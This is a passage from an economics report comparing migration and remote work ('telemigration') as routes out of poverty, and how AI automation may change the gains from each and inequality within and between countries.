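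Hirsch concludes that it is too soon to say that AI will offset ageing and end rich countries' need for migrants. He also expects AI to eventually limit the offshoring of software development and customer service. If he is right about both, there will be less remote work for people abroad, while in-person jobs in rich countries will remain.

Some people who might have worked remotely would then train for jobs that require them to move. A study that Clemens cites found that when the United States temporarily issued more visas to nurses between 2000 and 2007, so many Filipinos enrolled in nursing courses that the Philippines ended up with more nurses despite the departures. A call-centre agent in Manila who loses her job to AI might make the same choice, if a rich country offered enough visas to make the training worthwhile.

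### Do closed borders cause automation?

Lant Pritchett, a development economist, thinks migration policy determines how many in-person jobs machines will take. In *The Future of Jobs Is Facing One, Maybe Two, of the Biggest...* (2019), he argues that the world has plenty of drivers and shop staff, but visa rules make them artificially expensive in rich countries. In his view, companies therefore pay top engineers, some of the world's scarcest talent, to design machines that replace these workers.

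Pritchett compares the visa barrier to America's old limit on sugar imports. In 1987 foreign sugar cost 18.5 cents a kilogram delivered to the United States but sold there for 48.1 cents, the same gap a 160% tariff would create. By the same calculation, if migrants earn 3.95 times what they would at home, the lower bound for the median country, the visa barrier is equivalent to a 295% tariff on their labour.

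The end of the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexicans to work on American farms until 1964, supports part of the argument. Pritchett cites a study by Clemens, Lewis and Postel, who found that farm wages and employment for Americans did not rise when the migrants left. They concluded that farmers had switched to machines where they could and otherwise grown less. But some of the machines, such as tomato harvesters, already existed. The episode therefore shows that a shortage of migrants can make employers adopt machines, but not that it leads engineers to invent them.

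Pritchett's argument fits driverless trucks and care robots better than it fits chatbots. American companies could already buy customer support and programming from India or the Philippines without visas, yet AI is automating this work faster than plumbing or nursing. Access to cheap foreign labour evidently didn't prevent that. Pritchett accepts part of this point. In the Brookings debate, he said that some progress in computing "just happened to us", whereas companies must make a deliberate effort to build machines that handle physical objects.

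The journalist Matt Yglesias, who chaired the debate, suggested that voters who oppose immigration might prefer automation for the same reason Pritchett dislikes it, which is that driverless taxis, for example, let a country manage without migrant taxi drivers. Pritchett replied that governments could instead meet voters' wish for control with temporary work visas. When they discussed paying carers more, Yglesias supported Pritchett's side by pointing out that natives who move into care have to leave other productive work. AI weakens this point, because little is lost if the work they leave has already been automated.

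Automation in rich countries can also reduce what workers earn in poor ones. Pritchett complained that the supermarket chain Carrefour had introduced self-checkout in Kenya, where cashiers are plentiful and their wages are low. If automation replaces workers in both rich and poor countries, pay could fall in both, and the gain from moving could rise or fall. Johnson expected AI to damage jobs in lower-income countries at least as much as in the United States, and feared that it would widen the income gap if those countries were less able to adapt.

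### When more people want to move than can

A change in the gain from moving affects how many people want to go, but the number who go also depends on job offers and visas.

| Scenario | Office workers | Carers, builders and other in-person workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises remote pay | Fewer want to move, though capped visas may still run out | Little change |
| AI takes remote work but rich-country office jobs remain | More want to move; numbers rise only where visas aren't capped | Some office workers retrain to join them |
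| AI also takes rich-country office jobs | Fewer job offers, so fewer move | More competition from laid-off natives |
| Ageing and higher incomes raise demand for care | Little direct effect | More jobs; numbers depend on visas |
| Robots take over physical work | Little direct effect | Fewer jobs, so fewer move |

For most kinds of in-person work, far more people already want to move than there are visas. If everyone who told Gallup they would like to move permanently could go to the country they chose, the number of young people would more than double in the typical country among the best-paying third, according to Pritchett. A further rise in the gain from moving would mostly add to the number of people who want a visa and can't get one. Britain stopped letting care homes recruit new workers from abroad in July 2025, so higher care pay there can't bring in more carers by that route.

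A longer queue makes each visa more valuable. In his study of the H-1B lotteries, Clemens treats the extra pay left after covering the higher cost of living abroad as the price of a visa limit. This price rises when the gain from moving rises and the limit stays the same, and other people can take part of it. A carer who gains $25,000 a year from a two-year job could pay a recruiter $20,000 and still be $30,000 better off.

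Some people migrate without a visa. Pritchett argues that a shortage of legal routes encourages unauthorised migration when employers still want workers, and notes that almost 9,000 people died trying to migrate in 2024. He told Fortune that the way to secure the American border is to give companies and workers a legal way to meet the economy's needs. Unauthorised migration is more likely for carers than for programmers, because a family can pay a carer in cash, while a software company usually checks that its staff have the right to work.

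Some migrants could go to new destinations instead. Clemens expects Mexico and Vietnam to become major destinations. Without migration, according to Clemens, the number of working-age people for each older person will fall from 8.0 in 2026 to 4.1 in 2046 in Mexico, and from 6.7 to 3.4 in Vietnam. Pay in both countries is much lower than in Germany, so a carer would gain less by moving there, but she might be able to get in.

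Pritchett proposes that rich countries admit many more workers for a limited time, without a path to citizenship. He calculates that the 32 rich democracies would need 351 million extra workers in 2050 to keep today's balance between workers and older people. Even if migrants from poorer countries made up a quarter of the population, these democracies would be 270 million workers short. These figures measure the shortfall, not how many migrants voters would accept. Longer working lives could halve Europe's share of the shortfall, but 72% of Germans aged 65 to 69 would have to work or look for work, compared with 21% in 2020.

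Temporary visas would let more carers move, but each would gain less than a permanent migrant. If moving costs $6,000, a worker who stays two years spends $3,000 per year of work abroad, compared with $600 for one who stays ten years. A temporary worker also misses much of the benefit of moving beyond pay, such as the chance to raise her children in a safer country with better schools.

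## What this means for inequality between and within countries

A person's income depends heavily on the country they live in. Migration and telemigration could both make the world more equal, but they help different people, in different numbers.

### How much income depends on location

In *Global Inequality of Opportunity*, Milanovic (2015) used household surveys from around 2008 to divide the population of each of 117 countries into 100 income groups. Country alone explained about two-thirds of the variation in log income between these groups, weighted by population. The poorest 1% of Germans averaged about $2,200 a year after adjusting for prices, a higher income than that of about 60% of Chinese people.

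Milanovic estimates the income premium for living in the United States rather than the Democratic Republic of Congo, the poorest country in the data, at 355%. This figure is probably a difference in logarithms written as a percentage, which would make American incomes about 35 times Congolese ones (e^3.55 ≈ 35). If it is an ordinary percentage, American incomes were only about 4.5 times as high.

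Income gaps between countries have narrowed since 2000. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has everything. Milanovic (2024) found in *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* that the world's Gini fell from 70 around 2000 to 60 in 2018, mainly because incomes in Asia grew fast. According to Axios' *Global inequality at lowest level in nearly 150 years* (2023), differences between countries accounted for 63 points in 1988 and 47 in 2018. That is still nearly four-fifths of the total.

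The share of global inequality due to differences between countries is lower when it is measured by spending and with a different index. *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) estimates that it was about 70% in 2000 and projects that it will fall below half by the mid-2030s, although the title of one of the paper's charts implies that it already has. The average American consumed 16 times as much as the average Indian in 2000 and consumes eight times as much now.

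Milanovic is less confident that the gap will keep closing. Average incomes stopped converging after 2018, partly because of the pandemic. China has also become rich enough that its growth no longer reduces world inequality much, so the trend now depends more on India and the large African countries.

Migration and telemigration affect these statistics differently. Suppose that ten people in a rich country earn $40,000 each and ten people in a poor country earn $4,000 each, adjusted for local prices. One person from the poor country then starts earning $20,000.

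| | Average in the rich country | Average in the poor country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $40,000 | $4,000 | 10.0 |
| She migrates | $38,200 | $4,000 | 9.5 |
| She works remotely from home | $40,000 | $5,600 | 7.1 |

She gains $16,000 whether she migrates or works remotely from home, and inequality among the 20 people is the same in both cases. But the gap between the two countries' average incomes narrows much more if she stays, because her income still counts towards the poor country's average. Country averages therefore leave out most of what migrants gain by moving.

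### Comparing the two in size

A rough way to compare migration with telemigration is to multiply the number of workers in each by their average gain per year. *Abundance from Abroad* (Khanna, Murathanoglu and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN count of 210 million migrants from developing countries in 2019. According to ILO and UN DESA figures, about half of all migrants have jobs, and about two-thirds of migrant workers are in high-income countries. If those shares also hold for migrants from developing countries, about 70 million of them work in high-income countries.

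The table uses Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett's estimates of the gain per migrant for men with modest schooling who move to the United States. Haitians gain about $5,000 a year, Filipinos and Mexicans about $10,000, and Nigerians more than $16,000. The average across the 42 home countries is about $13,700.

Nobody has counted telemigrants. Upwork's clients spend about $4 billion a year, enough to hire only about 110,000 people full-time at the median rate of $18 an hour. Other platforms and salaried remote jobs must add many more, so the table uses assumed totals of one, three and ten million. Ten million is a high figure because it is close to the rough estimate of 11 million Indians in all jobs that depend on digital exports, most of which probably pay local salaries. The gains are based on the earlier example of an Indian programmer who sells 50%, 75% or 100% of full-time hours to American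 clients.

| Case | Workers | Gain per worker (PPP dollars a year) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration, low | 50 million | $5,000 | $250 billion |
| Migration, middle | 70 million | $10,000 | $700 billion |
| Migration, high | 100 million | $13,700 | $1,370 billion |
| Telemigration, low | 1 million | $15,100 | $15 billion |
| Telemigration, middle | 3 million | $31,900 | $96 billion |
| Telemigration, high | 10 million | $48,700 | $487 billion |

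By the middle estimates, migrants gain about seven times as much in total as telemigrants. Telemigrants gain more only if the highest estimate for telemigration and the lowest estimate for migration are both right. The comparison probably overstates the gains from telemigration, because most remote workers earn less than programmers. Matching the middle estimate for migration would take more than 14 million full-time programming jobs at these rates.

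Both totals are small relative to world output, which is roughly $200 trillion a year at purchasing power parity. Even the high estimate for migration is less than 1% of that. Growth in China and India has done far more to reduce inequality than either migration or remote work.

### Money sent home

Migrants share their gains with people who stayed. Migrants and other workers abroad sent about $653 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2024, out of $856 billion worldwide, according to the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home*. UN DESA's *Monthly Briefing on the World Economic Situation and Prospects* (2025) reports that in both 2023 and 2024, these remittances exceeded foreign direct investment and aid to developing countries combined. The Inter-American Development Bank (2026) estimates that Latin America and the Caribbean received a record $173.7 billion in 2025,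 up 7.3% from 2024.

The size of these flows suggests the low estimate for migration is too low. If 50 million migrants had sent all $653 billion, each would have sent about $13,000 a year, more than twice the assumed gain.

The World Bank's *Tracking the changing role of foreign direct investment and remittances* shows that India received $138 billion in remittances in 2024. Its digitally delivered exports were worth $328 billion in 2025. If half of that, $164 billion, goes on pay, India already earns more from selling office work than from its emigrants. By contrast, the poorest countries, those eligible for the World Bank's cheapest loans, received $189 billion in remittances, while all of Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean exported only $34 billion of telecommunications and computer services.

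### What migrant pay did for Philippine provinces

Remittances could only pay for consumption, or they could also help a local economy grow. It is hard to tell which by comparing provinces, because prosperous ones may already send more migrants. Khanna and colleagues used the 1997 Asian financial crisis to address this problem, because it abruptly changed the value of Filipino migrants' pay. The Japanese yen rose 32% against the peso and the Saudi riyal 52%, while the South Korean won fell 4%. These changes largely lasted for two decades.

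Each province had its own mix of destinations. In 1995 migrants in Japan earned 3,540 pesos for every resident of Bulacan province but only 332 for every resident of Leyte, so the stronger yen was worth about 1,130 pesos per resident to Bulacan and 106 to Leyte. Khanna and colleagues added up these effects for 74 provinces:

shock = sum over destinations of (migrant pay per resident in 1995 × rise in the destination's currency)

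The estimates control for how much each province's migrants earned in total before the crisis, so the comparison is between provinces that depended on migrants to a similar degree but had sent them to different countries. The table shows the effect of a shock that is larger by one standard deviation (93 pesos per resident).

| Yearly income per resident, 2009–2015 | Gain in pesos | Gain on the level before the crisis |
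|---|---|---|
| Earned abroad by migrants | 569 | 13.9% |
| Earned in the province | 1,696 | 6.5% |
| Total | 2,265 | 7.5% |

Three-quarters of the gain came from income earned in the Philippines, mostly outside farming. The share of adults who had finished college rose by 0.42 percentage points, from about 12%. More people migrated, and more of the migrants had degrees. Khanna and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the total gain to education.

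These effects are surprisingly large. One extra peso of migrant pay per resident in 1997 led to about 18 pesos of extra local income a year by 2009–2015, with a margin of error from roughly 7 to 29. To check whether this is plausible, Khanna and colleagues assume that 64% of migrants' pay returns home and that each peso spent there creates 2.9 pesos of local income. The second figure comes from a study of credit in India. Each initial extra peso of migrant pay grew to about six, so spending alone would add about 11 pesos (6.12 × 0.64 × 2.9). Education and investment in small businesses could account for the rest.

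The exchange rates could also have affected provinces through trade. The results barely changed when Khanna and colleagues accounted for each province's exposure to imports and exports, and provinces with larger shocks did not export more manufactured goods. Provinces with ties to Japan or Saudi Arabia might have grown faster anyway, but their incomes were not growing noticeably faster than those of other provinces before 1997.

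### Could remote pay do the same?

A remote worker spends most of her pay at home. If a migrant earns $1,000 and sends 64% of it home, the home economy receives $640, whereas a remote worker with the same earnings might spend $900 locally. But migrants usually earn more. The Indian programmer in the earlier example would earn $78,400 in the United States or $26,100 from American clients, so India would receive more from her as a migrant only if she sent home over a third of her American pay. Many settled migrants send much less. India's remittances average between $7,000 and $8,000 for each of its about 18 million emigrants.

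The home country's government can also tax a remote worker's income, whereas a migrant pays income tax mainly to the host country. But it may collect little, because foreign clients don't usually report freelancers' pay to tax offices in countries such as Pakistan or the Philippines, and some governments deliberately keep the tax low. Pakistan, for example, has taxed registered IT exporters at only 0.25% of their export income.

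Remote pay probably also reaches different places than migrants' pay does. Filipino migrants include maids and construction workers, whose families live all over the country. People with remote office jobs are more likely to live in or near large cities, so their spending would support shops and builders in places that are already better off. No study has traced remote earnings through a local economy for as long as Khanna and colleagues traced migrants' pay.

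Emigrants do more than send money home. Yang and colleagues conclude that they also help their home countries by passing on knowledge and building networks that bring in trade and investment. Remote workers could pass on a good deal of knowledge too, since they learn foreign firms' methods while living among people who could use them.

### Who can telemigrate

Many poor people lack the basic requirements for remote work. About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank and its partners. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, estimated in 2025 that 23% of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Many of those who are online have only a phone with a small data allowance, which is enough for messages but not for a day of video calls.

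Workers also need a way to get paid. Pakistan and Bangladesh became major suppliers of freelancers even though PayPal did not serve either country for years, so freelancers there evidently found other routes. These can be expensive. According to the World Bank, migrants pay an average of about 4% of the amount sent for digital transfers and about 7% for cash transfers, and costs are highest in sub-Saharan Africa.

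Lack of schooling and English excludes more people. University enrolment in sub-Saharan Africa equals about 9% of the university-age population, and in India's 2011 census roughly one person in ten reported speaking English. AI translation may lower the language barrier, but someone who has never worked in an office still has little to offer a foreign employer. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) shows that office and other knowledge-based occupations make up 61% of jobs in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

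Multiplying these percentages together would understate how many people could work remotely, because people who meet one requirement tend to meet the others. A graduate in Maputo probably has electricity, a bank account and some English. A farmer's daughter in the north of Mozambique may have none of them, and giving her only one would not get her a remote job. She might still be able to migrate as a carer or farmworker if a country would admit her.

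### Inequality inside poor countries

Remote work therefore tends to help people who were already doing well. In India, office and knowledge workers hold 14% of jobs but earn 30.4% of all wages, by Murugan and colleagues' figures, so they earn about 2.7 times as much as other workers. Suppose that one in ten of them, or about seven million people, tripled their pay by working for foreign clients:

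- Total wages in India would rise by about 6%
- Office workers' share of all wages would rise from 30.4% to 34.4%
- Other workers would earn the same as before, until the new money reached them

The gap between India and America would narrow while the gap within India widened. If the remote workers spent their money locally, cooks, drivers and shopkeepers would earn more too, but they could also face higher rents.

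Remote work could let women earn from home when family duties or unsafe transport keep them out of offices. But in India and Pakistan, women are more likely than men to work on farms or in household businesses, so fewer of them have the experience that foreign clients want.

Local employers may lose staff to foreign ones. Suppose a bank in Johannesburg pays an engineer $20,000 a year for work worth $30,000 to it. A London client offers her $45,000 to work remotely. The bank can't match the offer without losing money, so she accepts it. She gains $25,000 and the bank loses the $10,000 it made from employing her, which leaves South Africa $15,000 better off. If she also trained junior staff or maintained a payment system that other firms relied on, the country could lose more than it gained.

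The bank would also lose her if she emigrated. As a remote worker, she still spends money in Johannesburg and can return to a local job or start a firm there. Public services are at greater risk of losing staff, because a health ministry often can't raise one programmer's salary without breaking its pay scale. Higher pay could also draw more people into computing, as the Philippine study and the Indian IT boom suggest, but training them takes years.

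### Office workers in rich countries

Migrants in rich countries often compete for cleaning and building work, while telemigrants compete for office work. By the same arithmetic, American office and knowledge workers earn about 1.8 times as much as other workers, so remote competition could make pay in rich countries more equal. If competition from abroad cut office and knowledge workers' pay by 5%, their share of all wages would fall from 74.2% to about 73.2%. Nurses and plumbers would earn the same as before and might pay less for accounting.

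This average combines office workers in different positions. Call-centre agents and data-entry clerks earn much less than lawyers and face more direct competition from foreign workers. The savings may also go to shareholders instead of customers. The World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* reports that the richest tenth of adults own three-quarters of the world's wealth, so higher profits would mostly go to people who are already rich. So far there is little sign that remote competition alone has greatly reduced pay or employment. Ozimek's data, which end before the pandemic, showed no large loss of exposed jobs.

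### Why AI could widen the gap between countries

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that AI could reverse poor countries' progress. Poor countries have grown by selling goods and services that use a lot of cheap labour. If machines replace that labour, the price of what these countries sell falls, and the income goes to the owners of the machines, who mostly live in rich countries. A government can tax the winners to compensate the losers within its own country, but not across borders.

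Suppose an American company pays a Philippine firm $3 to handle a customer's call. If AI can do it for 50 cents, the company saves $2.50 and the Philippines loses $3 of exports. Filipinos also benefit from cheap AI, but they would have to save a great deal on their own purchases to make up for the lost income.

*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by economists at the International Monetary Fund, reaches a similar conclusion about growth. In their model, AI raises growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, because rich countries have more work that AI can assist and are better prepared to use it. Better preparation in poor countries narrows the gap but doesn't close it. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly each country adopts AI.

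The UN's development agency, UNDP, has issued the most prominent warning that AI could widen inequality between countries. According to its report, *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people in some rich countries use AI tools, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, told reporters that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries" (Khaleej Times, *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns*, 2025). UNDP's press release, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), says only that this could happen without strong policy action. When presenting the report, Schellekens also reminded the audience that Thomas Edison had expected films to replace books in schools (Schellekens, *The Next Great Divergence*, 2025).

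Slow adoption can't by itself make poor countries poorer. If AI raises American incomes by 20% and leaves Malawian incomes unchanged, the ratio between them grows by 20%, but Malawians are no poorer. They become poorer only if AI also reduces demand for what they sell, as Korinek and Stiglitz fear. India and the Philippines have more to lose in this way than Malawi, which exports mainly tobacco.

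Murugan and colleagues measured how exposed 141 countries are to AI. They took an ILO estimate of how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up and averaged it over each country's jobs. Luxembourg scored highest at 0.37 and Burundi lowest at 0.14. Countries with higher scores used AI more, but national income and the share of office jobs predicted use just as well, so the index adds little new information. It also treats each occupation as the same in every country and leaves out China. Most importantly, exposure can mean higher productivity or lost jobs. If it mostly means lost jobs, workers in rich countries are at greater risk than those in poor ones.

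### The case for catching up

Optimists reply that poor countries gain most from AI because they are short of the expertise it supplies. Frey makes a similar argument, and the call-centre study supports it, since novices improved most. Some evidence from schools also supports it. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, students who used an AI tutor after school for six weeks scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI.

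In a less encouraging trial, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no average effect on their business results. Those who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, perhaps because they asked for help with harder problems. If this is typical, AI could widen gaps within poor countries even where it helps their best firms catch up with foreign ones.

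Roughly one person in eight in developing countries uses AI, compared with more than one in four in developed countries. Developing countries have nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users, by UNDP's count, but about five-sixths of its people.

Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues expect countries' living standards to keep converging over the next decade, and consider the break-up of world trade the biggest risk. But they base this on growth projections and don't examine what would happen if AI took over the work that poor countries export. The stall in convergence after 2018 isn't evidence for the pessimists either, because it began before generative AI was widely used.

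AI can also affect a poor country through the money its migrants send home. Remittances equalled 47.9% of Tajikistan's output in 2024, and about four-fifths of them come from Russia. To account for this, Murugan and colleagues raise Tajikistan's exposure score from 0.222 to 0.300, roughly Russia's level. This looks too high, since an average weighted by the remittance share would give about 0.26. The method also assumes that Tajiks in Russia do the same mix of jobs as everyone else there. Many work in construction, which AI has barely touched, so their families' income may be safer than that of a Manila household that depends on a call-centre job.
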